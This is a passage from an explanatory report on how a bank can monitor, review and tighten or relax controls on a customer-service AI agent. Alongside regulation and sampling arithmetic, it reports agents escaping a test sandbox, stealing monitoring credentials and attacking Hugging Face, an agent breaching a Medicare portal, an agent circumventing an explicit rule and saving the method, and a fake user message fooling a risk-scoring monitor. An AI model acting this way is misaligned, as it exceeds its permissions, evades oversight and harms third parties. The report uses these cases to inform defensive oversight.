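Checked outcomes are often scarce as well as slow to arrive. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines a few checked outcomes with many machine-labelled ones while keeping a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Banerjee and Raju's own system also estimates whether the data, the hardware or the model is causing a rise in risk. Its guarantees depend on assumptions that a bank would need to check for its own agent.

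### Forty-eight false alarms for each true one

A different problem with alarms on single actions is that harmful actions are so rare. Anthropic reported that auto mode's reviewer caught 83% of the harmful actions in one test and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones in another. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the agent's actions is harmful.

| | 2,000 actions a day | 1,000,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
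| Harmful actions | 1 every 5 days | 100 a day |
| True alarms | 1 every 6 days | 83 a day |
| False alarms | 8 a day | 4,000 a day |
| Share of alarms that are true | 2% | 2% |
| Time to read them all, at three minutes each | 25 minutes a day | 204 hours a day |

Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is the same in both columns. But one person can read the smaller queue quickly at the start of the day, while the larger one would take 41 people five hours each. Even the person reading the smaller queue sees about 48 false alarms for every true one, so the bank should plant errors in that queue, as it does for reviewers at the gate.

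Even if the detector caught every harmful action, its precision would rise only from 2.0% to 2.4%. To make half the alarms true at the present catch rate, the bank would have to cut false alarms fiftyfold, from 0.4% to 0.008% of harmless actions.

### Reading in proportion to risk

A bank with a million actions a day can't read every alarm, but it can use risk-weighted sampling, which means reading a larger share of the records where more harm is possible. The table divides the million actions in the same proportions as the smaller bank's actions. The numbers of harmful actions and the losses are assumptions.

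| Action | Actions a day | Harmful | Alarms (true ones) | Loss behind a true alarm | Average loss per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an account | 5,000 | 10 | 28 (8) | $5,000 | $1,470 |
| Pay a refund | 45,000 | 40 | 213 (33) | $500 | $78 |
| Change an address | 100,000 | 30 | 425 (25) | $1,000 | $59 |
| Answer a balance question | 850,000 | 20 | 3,417 (17) | $20 | $0.10 |

Reading an alarm takes three minutes, or about $3 of a person's time. That is well worth spending on alarms about closures, but not on most alarms about balances. The bank could read every alarm about closures, refunds and address changes, and one in 34 of those about balances. This would take eight people instead of 41, and they would see more than 99% of the losses behind the true alarms. If they read the same number of alarms at random, they would see 19%.

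The small sample of balance alarms is still useful because the bank's assumptions may be wrong. The bank estimates the total number of harmful answers by counting each one in the sample as 34. The estimate is correct on average but varies widely from day to day, because a single harmful answer in the sample adds 34 to that day's figure.

The bank must also sample actions that raised no alarm, because 17 harmful ones a day are among them. Reading 1,000 of these actions at random each day would find a harmful one about every two months. Reading 500 random closures a day instead would find a missed harmful closure about every six days.

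A program can apply the same principle to its own checks. Banerjee and Raju cite work by Hua and colleagues on combining monitors to catch as many bad outputs as possible within an average budget. A monitor that uses many resources might then examine only the actions flagged as suspicious by one that uses few.

### How long discovery took in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

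| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of an internal server that supplies software packages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff trace the activity to the test but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, another alarm leads staff to the break-in, and they take the server offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a rebuilt server |
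| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and 23 days after the alarm of 27 June. The tool had recorded the activity and raised the alarm, and the right people had received it and identified the source, but nobody took the last step of stopping the test.

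Stopping it might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later found another way out, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its account of the June alarm has little outside confirmation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

Even the alarm of 19 July didn't stop the agents at once. Less than three hours later, they read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder might use such credentials to interfere with the monitoring, which is a good reason to keep the credentials away from any system the agent can reach.

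OpenAI's most severe alarms now page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. The bank could adopt the same rule for its eight alarms a day, but with 4,000 false alarms a day, the agent would hardly ever run. The rule therefore has to be limited to the alarms with the most at stake.

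OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the assessment favors the system because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

The other incident raised no alarm when it happened. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

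OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. The team found it in a review of old records that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the agency responsible for Medicare. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's security team found the message in a "daily sweep" almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

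The total delay was therefore about 12 weeks, and a faster detector would have removed only the first eight. The four weeks between discovery and the email mattered because OpenAI could stop its own agent but could not repair the portal. Until the agency knew, anyone else who found the same weakness might have used it. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

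The two incidents show that detection delay has parts that need different remedies. Both involved research models in training or testing, so they can't show how quickly a bank would notice a fault in a customer-service agent. The bank should record when a fault in its agent began, when a signal first appeared, when a person saw the signal, when that person understood it, and when somebody stopped the harm. Before an incident occurs, it also needs to know whom to contact at every organisation its agent can affect.

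### What Articles 26 and 72 of the EU AI Act require

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. They must keep the logs it generates, where they control them, for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately. A bank meets the general duty to monitor by following the governance rules in financial services law.

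Article 72 covers providers, which develop the system or put it on the market under their own name. They must collect data on its performance from deployers or other sources throughout its lifetime, and analyse the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the provider must include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. A bank that builds its own high-risk agent is both provider and deployer.

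Neither article sets a time limit for detecting faults. Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, normally 15 days at most, but they run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that takes a year to notice an incident can still meet the deadline. Six months of logs can also be too few. Anthropic found its fourth testing incident in August, although it dated from January, and might have missed it with only six months of records.

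As with Article 14, the bank's agent would probably fall outside these duties in its present form.

### What monitoring costs

Storage is the cheapest part of keeping logs. If the record of each action takes 20 kilobytes, 2,000 actions a day fill about 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. A million actions a day fill about 7 terabytes a year. Saving a full copy of the account at every action could multiply these figures many times, so the bank should decide which details someone reading the log would need.

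Privacy is a more serious problem. The logs hold customers' conversations, balances and addresses, so a thief who can't break into the bank's main systems may find the same information in logs that are less well protected. The bank could keep the decision, the amount, the type of business and the versions for several years, delete the conversations sooner, and record everyone who opens one. Zabolotnii's log stores a digital fingerprint of the input, which can later prove that a text is unchanged but can't show that a customer was talking about a hotel. Deleting conversations early protects customers but makes some old faults impossible to investigate.

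Monitoring the controls also means monitoring the employees who review requests. A reviewer who learns that a low refusal rate attracts attention may refuse a few harmless requests to look careful. Her results on planted errors are a fairer measure, because she could not improve them much by refusing at random without also raising her false alarm rate.

The time needed to read logs is easy to overlook. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack, which would take one person more than 850 hours to read at three minutes each. The Record reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse them with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work. The bank should find out whether its analysis tools will accept records of fraud or hacking before it has to depend on them. It should also assign each alarm to a named person and a deputy, and switch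 off any alarm if nobody can say how they would respond to it.

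## Periodic review by management, auditors and the board

An alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a set threshold. If someone chose the wrong measurement or threshold, the bank will get no warning, however closely it watches. It therefore needs people who periodically look beyond the daily figures and ask whether it is measuring and limiting the right things.

### Questions for a scheduled review

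Reviewers can start with the $500 limit. The agent pays about 8,100 refunds in a 90-day quarter. Suppose reviewers sort them by size and find 900 between $480 and $500, but only 60 between $460 and $480. No refund broke the rule, so no alarm went off. But customers seem to have learned where the limit is, and the bank may need to send some refunds under the limit to a person as well.

Reviewers can also ask whether the agent should have a particular power at all. If a person spends ten minutes checking each of the ten daily closures, the agent probably saves the bank very little by proposing them. Staff could take the closures back, which would let the bank remove the agent's most dangerous permission. Monitoring can't settle this question, because the power might not be worth having even if every closure went perfectly.

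An organisation's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk it is willing to accept. Suppose the board will accept at most 12 wrongly closed accounts a year. If staff recheck every closure in a quarter and find no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is three wrong closures a quarter, or 12 a year. This is only just enough to show that the agent is within the limit. A month without mistakes gives an upper bound of 36 a year, so one such month is not enough. The board can combine results from several months, but only if the agent has not changed during that time.

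People who monitor only one system can't see the bank's total losses. If three of the bank's AI systems pay money to customers, and each is allowed to lose $60,000 a year, all three can stay within their limits while the bank loses $180,000, which is too much if the board has agreed to a total of $150,000. The three systems may also run on the same supplier's model, so they could all go wrong in the same week.

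Some changes that matter happen outside the bank. If fraudsters get better software for imitating customers, the agent's identity check becomes weaker although nobody at the bank has changed anything. The bank's change log would have no entry for that, so it would not trigger a review. In its draft guidelines of November 2025, Singapore's MAS expected institutions to review regularly whether their risk management was keeping up with developments in AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

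### Who reviews what

The bank could divide the work on its agent like this. The intervals are illustrative.

| Reviewer | Interval | Main question | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating managers | Every month | Is the agent doing its job within its limits? | Instructions and staffing |
| Independent validators | Every six months, and after a material change | Are the tests, ratings and thresholds still right? | The tier and the conditions of use |
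| Internal audit | Every year | Did people carry out the checks that the bank's rules require? | Nothing directly, but it reports to the board |
| The board | A report every quarter and a full discussion every year | Should the bank accept this risk? | The purpose, the risk appetite and the budget |

Operating managers know the work best, but they are biased. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), its version of the 2011 American guidance, notes that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. During the hotel fault, guests who received $180 too much were presumably pleased, so a manager who looked at customer satisfaction that month would have had no reason to ask questions.

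Validators should not have a stake in the agent's success. Under the 2011 guidance, model validators needed explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and the bank could tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. The register of models was also to include how long each model was expected to remain valid. A similar expiry date seems useful for any agent.

Internal auditors check that validation happened on time, that the register is complete, and that the validators had good reasons for their findings, without repeating the validators' work. Suppose the bank's rules require a test of every new instruction, and staff skipped it for one instruction in ten. An auditor who picks 29 instructions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one without a test record, and she doesn't need to know anything about hotels to do this. The FDIC also wanted auditors who had done some of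 the validation to stay out of the assessment of the overall system, since they would be assessing their own work.

The board should decide questions that others have a stake in or lack the authority to settle. For example, the customer-service manager wants to keep the agent running, and a validator can object to the agent closing accounts but can't decide that the bank will stop using it for that. The board can't read conversations or recalculate ratings itself, and trying to would be a poor use of directors' time.

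### How American supervisors gave up the yearly review

The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year. The reviewer had to determine whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was sufficient, and could simply confirm the earlier work. Supervisors also considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval, but let each bank choose the interval.

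The Federal Reserve and its partners dropped that minimum in April 2026, and the two texts differ on more than the calendar.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of review | At least yearly for each model | Depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, its data and other practical limits |
| Policies | The board or its delegates approve them and review them yearly | Clear policies, with no interval for reviewing them |
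| Board of directors | Sets the framework with senior management and makes sure that model risk stays within its tolerance | No stated duties |
| Internal audit | Assesses the whole framework and reports its findings to the board or its delegate | Where a bank uses it for this purpose, generally evaluates whether the practices are rigorous and effective |

Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) also lists the removal of the annual review and of the board's explicit role. Patomak, a consultancy that sells banks advice on the new guidance, suggests that banks might keep yearly reviews for their most material models, especially those that depend on market assumptions. It adds that banks with more material model risk may continue to involve their boards. Patomak doesn't mention the change to internal audit, which may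 matter as much because auditors are the most likely to tell a board that nobody is doing the other reviews.

A good argument for dropping the yearly minimum is that it would free up time to review material models. Suppose a bank has 300 models, 60 of them material, and each yearly review takes 20 hours. The reviews take 6,000 hours a year, including 4,800 on models that could do little harm. If the bank spent all 6,000 hours on the material models, each would get 100 hours instead of 20.

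The argument for fixed review dates is that a model's owner can't easily dispute them. If the timing depends on purpose, method and "practical constraints", an owner who doesn't want a review this year can usually find a constraint to justify delaying it. A bank can combine flexible timing with firm deadlines by setting its own maximum interval for each tier, long for harmless models and short for material ones, and requiring someone outside the owner's team to agree to any extension.

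Nobody chose a year by calculating the best review interval for an agent like the bank's. In the simple inspection model, with two faults a year and a $4,000 review that finds every fault, a yearly review is best only if each undetected fault costs about $11 a day. If the review costs $40,000, the figure is about $110 a day. The hotel refunds cost $1,800 a day. A yearly review makes sense for an agent only if other controls find such faults much sooner, so that reviewers can look for problems that develop slowly.

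The retreat also changes less for agents than it seems to. The 2026 guidance excludes them, but the 2011 guidance already fit them awkwardly, because it covered methods that produce quantitative estimates, while an agent can take actions such as closing accounts. American supervisors have not settled the matter. They plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

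### Singapore puts the duty on the board

By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore's October 2026 guidelines cover agents. The Straits Times reports that the board and senior management must be responsible for regularly reviewing the institution's AI policies and risks, and must set up clear internal reporting for incidents. According to The Business Times, they are also to set the risk appetite, and institutions should regularly review their controls.

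Neither paper specifies how many months may pass between reviews, so a Singaporean bank may have as much freedom over timing as an American one. But the American guidance doesn't make any director responsible if a bank reviews its agent too seldom, while in Singapore a supervisor can ask the board when it last reviewed the agent and what it decided.

MAS doesn't require a separate AI committee where existing committees provide adequate oversight and coordination. That is probably wise for a bank with a few AI systems, since a new committee might lack the power to change a budget or withdraw a permission. But an existing committee with plenty of other business may give AI too little attention.

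### Reviews that start with an event

Even a thorough scheduled review can be out of date before anyone reads it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because models, the software around them and users' behaviour all change. The paper covers outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, but the bank's agent changes for the same reasons.

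They propose matching the kind of review to how quickly things change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. A major change, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover settings and behaviour that can change at any hour.

They also want each finding to come with its assumptions, and to lapse automatically when a main assumption no longer holds. The bank's validators could approve refunds on the conditions that the model version is unchanged, the limit is $500 and the agent pays no more than 120 refunds a day. If an engineer raised the limit to $5,000, the register would mark the approval as lapsed the same day, without waiting for anyone to decide whether the change was important. This works well for conditions that a program can check. It would be much harder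 to write a condition that detects a change in how customers use the agent.

Most changes are smaller than a new release, and somebody has to decide which ones to review. Suppose the agent's instructions and tools change 60 times a year and each review costs $4,000. Reviewing every change would cost the bank $240,000. Reviewing only the ten that look material would cost $40,000, but one of the other 50 might be material too. Without scheduled reviews, nobody would examine that change until it caused trouble. With a review every six months, the bank would examine it after three months on average.

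Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks committed the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still provides for risk reports and has a section on external review.

Who chooses the reviewers is a separate question from how often reviews happen. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of its board, the power to request external reviews of these reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. It also formalised regular briefings for the trust. To stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for outside audits. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and impose a waiting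 period on people who move between auditing and the industry.

Reviewers also differ in how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the highest level not yet feasible. The bank's board can ask how much its auditor took on trust. An auditor who draws her own sample from the raw logs gives the board much better evidence than one who reads a summary by the agent's owner.

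### A one-page report for the board

Directors often have only a few minutes for an item like this. The report below uses invented figures and covers the quarter of the hotel refunds. An exception is something that went ahead outside the bank's rules. A near miss is a harmful action that only the last remaining check stopped. An override is a person's decision to refuse what the agent proposed.

| Customer-service agent | This quarter | Last quarter | Comment |
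|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures | 2 of 900 | 0 of 900 | About 8 a year at this rate, but possibly as many as 25. The board's limit is 12. |
| Wrong refunds | 290 of 8,100 | 90 of 8,100 | One faulty instruction caused 200 of them and cost $36,000. The bank has recovered $9,000. |
| Exceptions | 2 | 1 | One instruction went live before testers had finished with it. The emergency permission for closures ran five days past its expiry date. |
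| Near misses | 3 | 1 | Impostors asked to close three accounts. Each time, the real customer objected after a notice reached her old address. |
| Overrides | 49 of 1,620 (3%) | 81 of 1,620 (5%) | Reviewers also caught only 52% of planted errors, down from 70%. |
| Detection delay | Typically 2 days, longest 23 | Typically 2 days, longest 6 | A hotel chain, not the bank, discovered the fault that lasted 23 days. |
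| Changes of tier | 2 | 0 | Refunds under a new instruction are now high for the first week. The tool that summarises notes is now medium, because staff use it for complaints. |
| Losses from all AI systems this year | $131,000 | $96,000 | The board's limit for the year is $150,000. |

The board has three decisions to make by 31 October:

1. May the agent continue to close accounts? Managers recommend giving closures back to staff until validators have finished new tests. This will happen automatically if the board doesn't decide.
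2. Will the bank pay for a second reviewer, or accept that people miss about half of the planted errors?
3. Should the agent's refund limit fall for the rest of the year, or will the board accept a larger loss?

The board needs both measures in the row on overrides. The override rate fell from 5% to 3%, and reviewers also did worse on planted errors, which suggests that the rate fell because they were missing more of the model's mistakes. A board that saw only the lower rate might take it as good news, since the FDIC treated a high rate of overrides as a likely sign that a model needs revision.

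The range in the first row is just as important. A system that normally produces four wrong closures a year could produce two in a quarter, but so could one that normally produces 25. Reporting only "eight a year, within the limit" would therefore be poor advice, even though the arithmetic is correct. In the 2011 guidance, supervisors also saw value in reports that include a range of estimates, which can show decision makers roughly how accurate and stable a model is.

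The report deliberately leaves out much of what the bank could include. The agent took 180,000 actions that quarter, and 292 were wrong refunds or closures. Counting only those mistakes, the agent's owner could truthfully report a 99.8% success rate, and the directors would move on to the next item. The owner should therefore not write the report alone. Each quarter, internal audit could choose one row of the report without warning and recalculate it from the raw records.

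### Whether agents have made the calendar obsolete

If the bank changes its agent materially every month, a yearly review describes the running system for only about one month in twelve. Frequent changes also undermine the evidence a review relies on. After six weeks without a wrong closure, the upper bound on wrong closures is still 26 a year. If the agent then changes in a way that could affect closures, the count restarts, and the bank can never show from its own records that it is within a limit of 12. On this reasoning, the bank should spend the money on alarms and testing each change.

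That argument is convincing for faults like paying out wrong refunds every day, because full reviews can't sensibly be held often enough to catch them as quickly as a program that runs every morning.

But alarms and event triggers depend on somebody knowing in advance what to look for. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI found serious incidents by searching old records that had not raised an alarm at the time. Because an incident prompted each search, they are better evidence for reviews after an incident than for reviews on a fixed date.

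Scheduled reviews are most useful when nothing seems to be wrong. The FDIC considered validation an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. In a quiet year at the bank, reviewers would grow used to approving requests, and managers would add powers one at a time. No incident would prompt a review, but a scheduled one would still take place.

None of these supervisors or researchers compared organisations that hold scheduled reviews with similar ones that don't, so the case for scheduled reviews rests on reasoning, and the right interval is uncertain. It seems best to use annual reviews to examine the agent's purpose, the risk appetite and the total risk across systems, rather than rely on them to find daily faults. Those three matters change slowly enough for a finding to stay useful for some months, and they are also the ones the bank's managers have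 the least reason to question themselves.

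## Tightening and relaxing controls as evidence arrives

Suppose the bank decides at a quarterly review to lower its refund limit from $500 to $400. Testers must try the new limit, engineers must put it into the gate, and somebody must watch whether customers start asking for $399. Each kind of check depends on evidence from the others, so the bank needs rules for when that evidence should make a control stricter or looser.

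### How the checks correct one another

The bank bases its first limits on test results because it has no other evidence before release. If the agent gets 6 of 1,000 test refunds below $500 wrong (0.6%) and 24 of 400 larger ones (6%), the bank has a reason to send the larger ones to a person.

Decisions at the gate reveal bad rules. If a rule blocks 40 refunds a week to customers with new accounts, and 38 of those customers phone and turn out to be owed the money, the rule is mostly delaying honest people. Approvals are harder to interpret. If another rule sends 300 refunds to a reviewer in a quarter and she approves them all, the rule may be useless, or she may have missed the bad ones. If four of the 300 were bad, a reviewer who catches 52% of planted errors would have about a 5% chance of missing all four, so her approvals don't rule that out. Somebody should recheck a sample of them before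 deleting the rule.

The bank uses monitoring results to update its ratings. If rechecks show that refunds made soon after an address change are wrong five times as often as others, those refunds belong in a higher tier. Thresholds change at periodic review, as with the $400 limit. The bank should also use faults it discovers late to improve the earlier checks. After the hotel refunds, for example, the testers can add a hotel bill to their cases, and engineers can have the gate look for card holds.

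This feedback can also mislead, because monitoring measures only the harm that gets past the check. If reviewers stop 50 wrong closures a year and one gets through, a manager who sees only the one may conclude that the reviewers are unnecessary, even though 51 would get through without them. When deciding whether to relax a check, the bank should therefore judge by the actions the agent proposed, including those that somebody stopped.

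### How fraud rates set the checks on European payments

European payment law has tied the strictness of a check to a measured record since 2019. When a customer pays online, her payment provider normally has to identify her by at least two of three things: something she knows, something she has and something she is. A password and a phone would do. This is strong customer authentication. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the provider may skip it for a payment that meets three conditions:

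- The amount is within a limit.
- The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment is at or below a reference rate.
- A risk analysis at the moment of payment finds no warning sign, such as unusual spending, malware or a payee in a high-risk place.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafted the reference rates, which appear in EBA (2017) as follows.

| Largest payment that may skip authentication | Highest fraud rate, remote card payments | Highest fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
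|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days. Fraud counts even if the provider gets the money back. The total includes payments with and without strong authentication.

Suppose a provider handles €400 million of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €200,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it may skip authentication for payments up to €250 but not up to €500. If fraud rises to €280,000, the rate becomes 0.07%. Under Article 20, the provider must tell its supervisor immediately and describe how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above 0.06% for two consecutive quarters, the provider loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250 but keeps it for smaller ones. It can use the exemption for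 the larger payments again after one quarter at or below 0.06%, once it has notified the supervisor and supplied evidence.

For card payments, the step up to €500 is the hardest. If fraud were equally likely at every payment size, the expected fraud on the largest card payment in each band would be at most 13 cents in the lowest band, 15 cents in the middle band and 5 cents in the highest. To exempt card payments of up to €500, a provider has to meet a fraud-rate limit one-thirteenth as high as the limit for €100. For credit transfers, the €500 limit is one-third as high.

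Providers that use this exemption must also have their method, model and reported fraud rates audited at least once a year. An external auditor must do the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that.

Later amendments to the regulation did not change Articles 18 to 20, but a wider reform is close. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has scheduled its final vote on a new Payment Services Regulation for 14 December 2026, and that most of it would apply from late 2028 or 2029. The lawyers Zammit and Savona say the compromise text keeps strong authentication, clarifies the exemption for low-risk payments and tasks the EBA with updating the technical standards. The percentages could therefore change, though the principle seems likely to remain.

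### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful feature of the payment rules is that a provider must have a low enough fraud rate before it can use the exemption. The EBA confirmed that there was no transitional period, so a provider that wanted the exemption on the first day, 14 September 2019, already needed that rate. The bank can likewise collect evidence before giving the agent more freedom, by having people decide on refunds while it records what the agent would have done.

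Permissions can also expire. Under the same regulation, a customer can check her balance online without strong authentication, unless it is her first time or more than 180 days have passed since she last used strong authentication to see it. Payments of up to €30 can also skip strong authentication, as long as the earlier payments since it was last used total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The bank could similarly let the agent pay a customer a few small refunds, then require a full check before the next one.

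This timing works poorly for AI controls. A provider can exceed its limit for two quarters before it has to stop, which may suit fraud that rises and falls gradually. But at $1,800 a day, the hotel fault would have cost $324,000 in 180 days, or about two quarters. A faulty instruction can also go from harmless to expensive in one afternoon, so the bank has to react to daily figures.

The larger difference is that card fraud is easier to count than an AI agent's mistakes. A cardholder who finds a payment she didn't make has a good reason to report it, and her bank can usually establish what happened. For many of an AI agent's mistakes, nobody is in a similar position to report them. Reid and colleagues observe that in software, programs can verify an agent's output and errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to judge the work. The customers who received $180 too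 much were even less likely to report the error.

A limit on the error rate can reward a bank for not looking for mistakes. Suppose two banks each use an AI agent that pays 8,100 refunds a quarter, and 90 of the refunds at each bank are wrong. One bank rechecks every refund and reports an error rate of 1.1%. The other waits for complaints, receives ten and reports 0.12%. If a supervisor applied a 0.13% limit to both, only the bank that rechecked its refunds would face tighter controls. An agent's error rate is usable only if it comes from checks on a random sample, and an auditor should repeat some of those checks.

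The payment rules limit a provider's overall fraud rate, which can obscure a much higher rate among exempted payments. Suppose exempted payments are 10% of a provider's total by value and have a fraud rate of 0.5%, while the rest have a rate of 0.02%. The overall rate is 0.068%, which is within the limit for €100, although fraud is 25 times as common among the exempted payments. A supervisor can find this because the European Commission requires providers to record fraud separately for each exemption. The bank should avoid this weakness by setting separate limits for actions that a person checked and actions that nobody checked.

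Finally, a large payment provider has enough transactions to measure a rate of 0.01%, but the bank often doesn't. By the 3/*n* rule, the bank would need 30,000 clean closures to show a rate that low, which would take more than eight years at ten closures a day.

### Earned autonomy

Researchers, AI developers and government institutes agreed on safety research priorities in Singapore in May 2026, and they recommend a similar approach for agents. People should approve an agent's important actions at first, and the organisation should relax this requirement as the agent demonstrates reliability. Developers should use performance data to decide when to relax it. The group describes the resulting autonomy as earned rather than granted by default.

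This is sensible for frequent, similar actions but much weaker for rare, large ones, because a record on small actions provides little evidence about them. Suppose 82 of the agent's 90 daily refunds are for $500 or less, six are above $600 and two are in between. If staff recheck every refund for a quarter and find no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.04% for the small refunds but 1.7% for the 180 refunds between $500 and $600.

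Raising the limit to $600 could then cost the bank up to $10 per refund in that band, before any recovery, while paying someone to review a refund for three minutes costs $3. The bank would need about 600 clean cases, or 300 days, before the possible loss fell to the cost of review. Ending these reviews would save only $6 a day. When an action is rare, evidence about it accumulates slowly, but continued review is usually cheap because there are few cases to check. The bank can therefore let the agent handle small refunds on its own once the evidence supports it, and keep checking the large ones.

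A clean record can also mean that nobody has tried to attack the system. Nobody has much reason to attempt an elaborate deception for a $20 refund. If the bank raises the limit to $5,000, fraudsters have a reason to try, and the old record contains no evidence about such attempts.

The bank also shouldn't credit the agent for errors that reviewers caught. If the agent proposed 20 wrong closures last quarter and people stopped 18, the bank should judge the agent on all 20, even though only two went through. Approvals are evidence of reliability only if someone later established that the approved actions were right. When the bank stops asking people to approve each action, it still has to send them a random sample, or it will stop collecting evidence. If a reviewer checks one refund a day and 5% are wrong, she will take 20 days on average to find a wrong one.

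A model update can void an agent's whole record, because that record shows how the earlier version behaved. The experts who met in Singapore want model developers to signal material changes, such as further training or new capabilities. But some agents change without an update. Zabolotnii describes a reported case of an open-source agent that wrote reusable skills for itself between tasks, without anyone reviewing them. The agent found a way around the rules of its environment, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved the method, which later rounds of self-improvement refined. The bank should treat such saved skills like new instructions and test them before the agent may use them.

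### Whether tightening should be easier than relaxing

In many designs for controlling agents, a program may tighten a control immediately, but a person has to decide to relax it. Zabolotnii proposes a version in which low confidence may reduce an agent's autonomy, but high confidence never waives an independent check. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) describe a more symmetric arrangement, in which compliant behaviour can widen what an agent may do and violations narrow it. They offer it as a research agenda in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, a paper from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, and do not claim that it works in production.

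The main argument for making controls harder to relax than to tighten is that the two mistakes have different consequences. If the bank pauses an instruction by mistake, some customers wait a day for their money, whereas the harm from mistakenly removing a check continues until somebody notices. The people who want a control relaxed, such as a manager with a backlog, also tend to be more persistent than those who want to keep it. Making them present evidence to someone else corrects for this.

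Automatic relaxing is also easier to exploit, because someone who can influence the score that loosens controls can get a harmful action through. Zabolotnii cites a test of a system that used a model to score the risk of each proposed action out of 10 and paused any action scoring 3 or more. The testers inserted a fake message from the user, which lowered the average score of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3, so the system would not have paused the action.

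The objections to asymmetry are nevertheless serious. If every incident adds a check and nobody removes one, the reviewers' work keeps growing. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 requests a day at three minutes each, and each incident adds ten more a day. After six incidents she has 160 requests, which fill an eight-hour day. Any further requests will pile up unless she reads faster, and if she does, the bank's checks will get weaker even though its rules have become stricter.

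False alarms add to the problem. With 50 monitoring charts, the bank might get one about every 11 days. If the bank tightens a control after each one and a committee takes 30 days to relax it, about three controls will be unnecessarily tight at any given time.

Attackers can also exploit automatic tightening. Someone who submits dozens of false refund claims might trigger a pause that stops honest customers from getting refunds.

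Tightening also harms some customers more than others. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe a lending program that lowers the scores of applicants it has little data about. The program passes its own check because it treats equal scores equally, yet people with short credit histories get fewer loans than equally reliable people with long ones. Successive tightenings at the bank could have a similar effect. A student who moves every year might trigger the rules on new accounts, recent address changes and unusual refunds, although each rule seemed reasonable when the bank adopted it. Before making any tightening permanent, the bank should count the honest customers it stops and check whether they are the same people each time.

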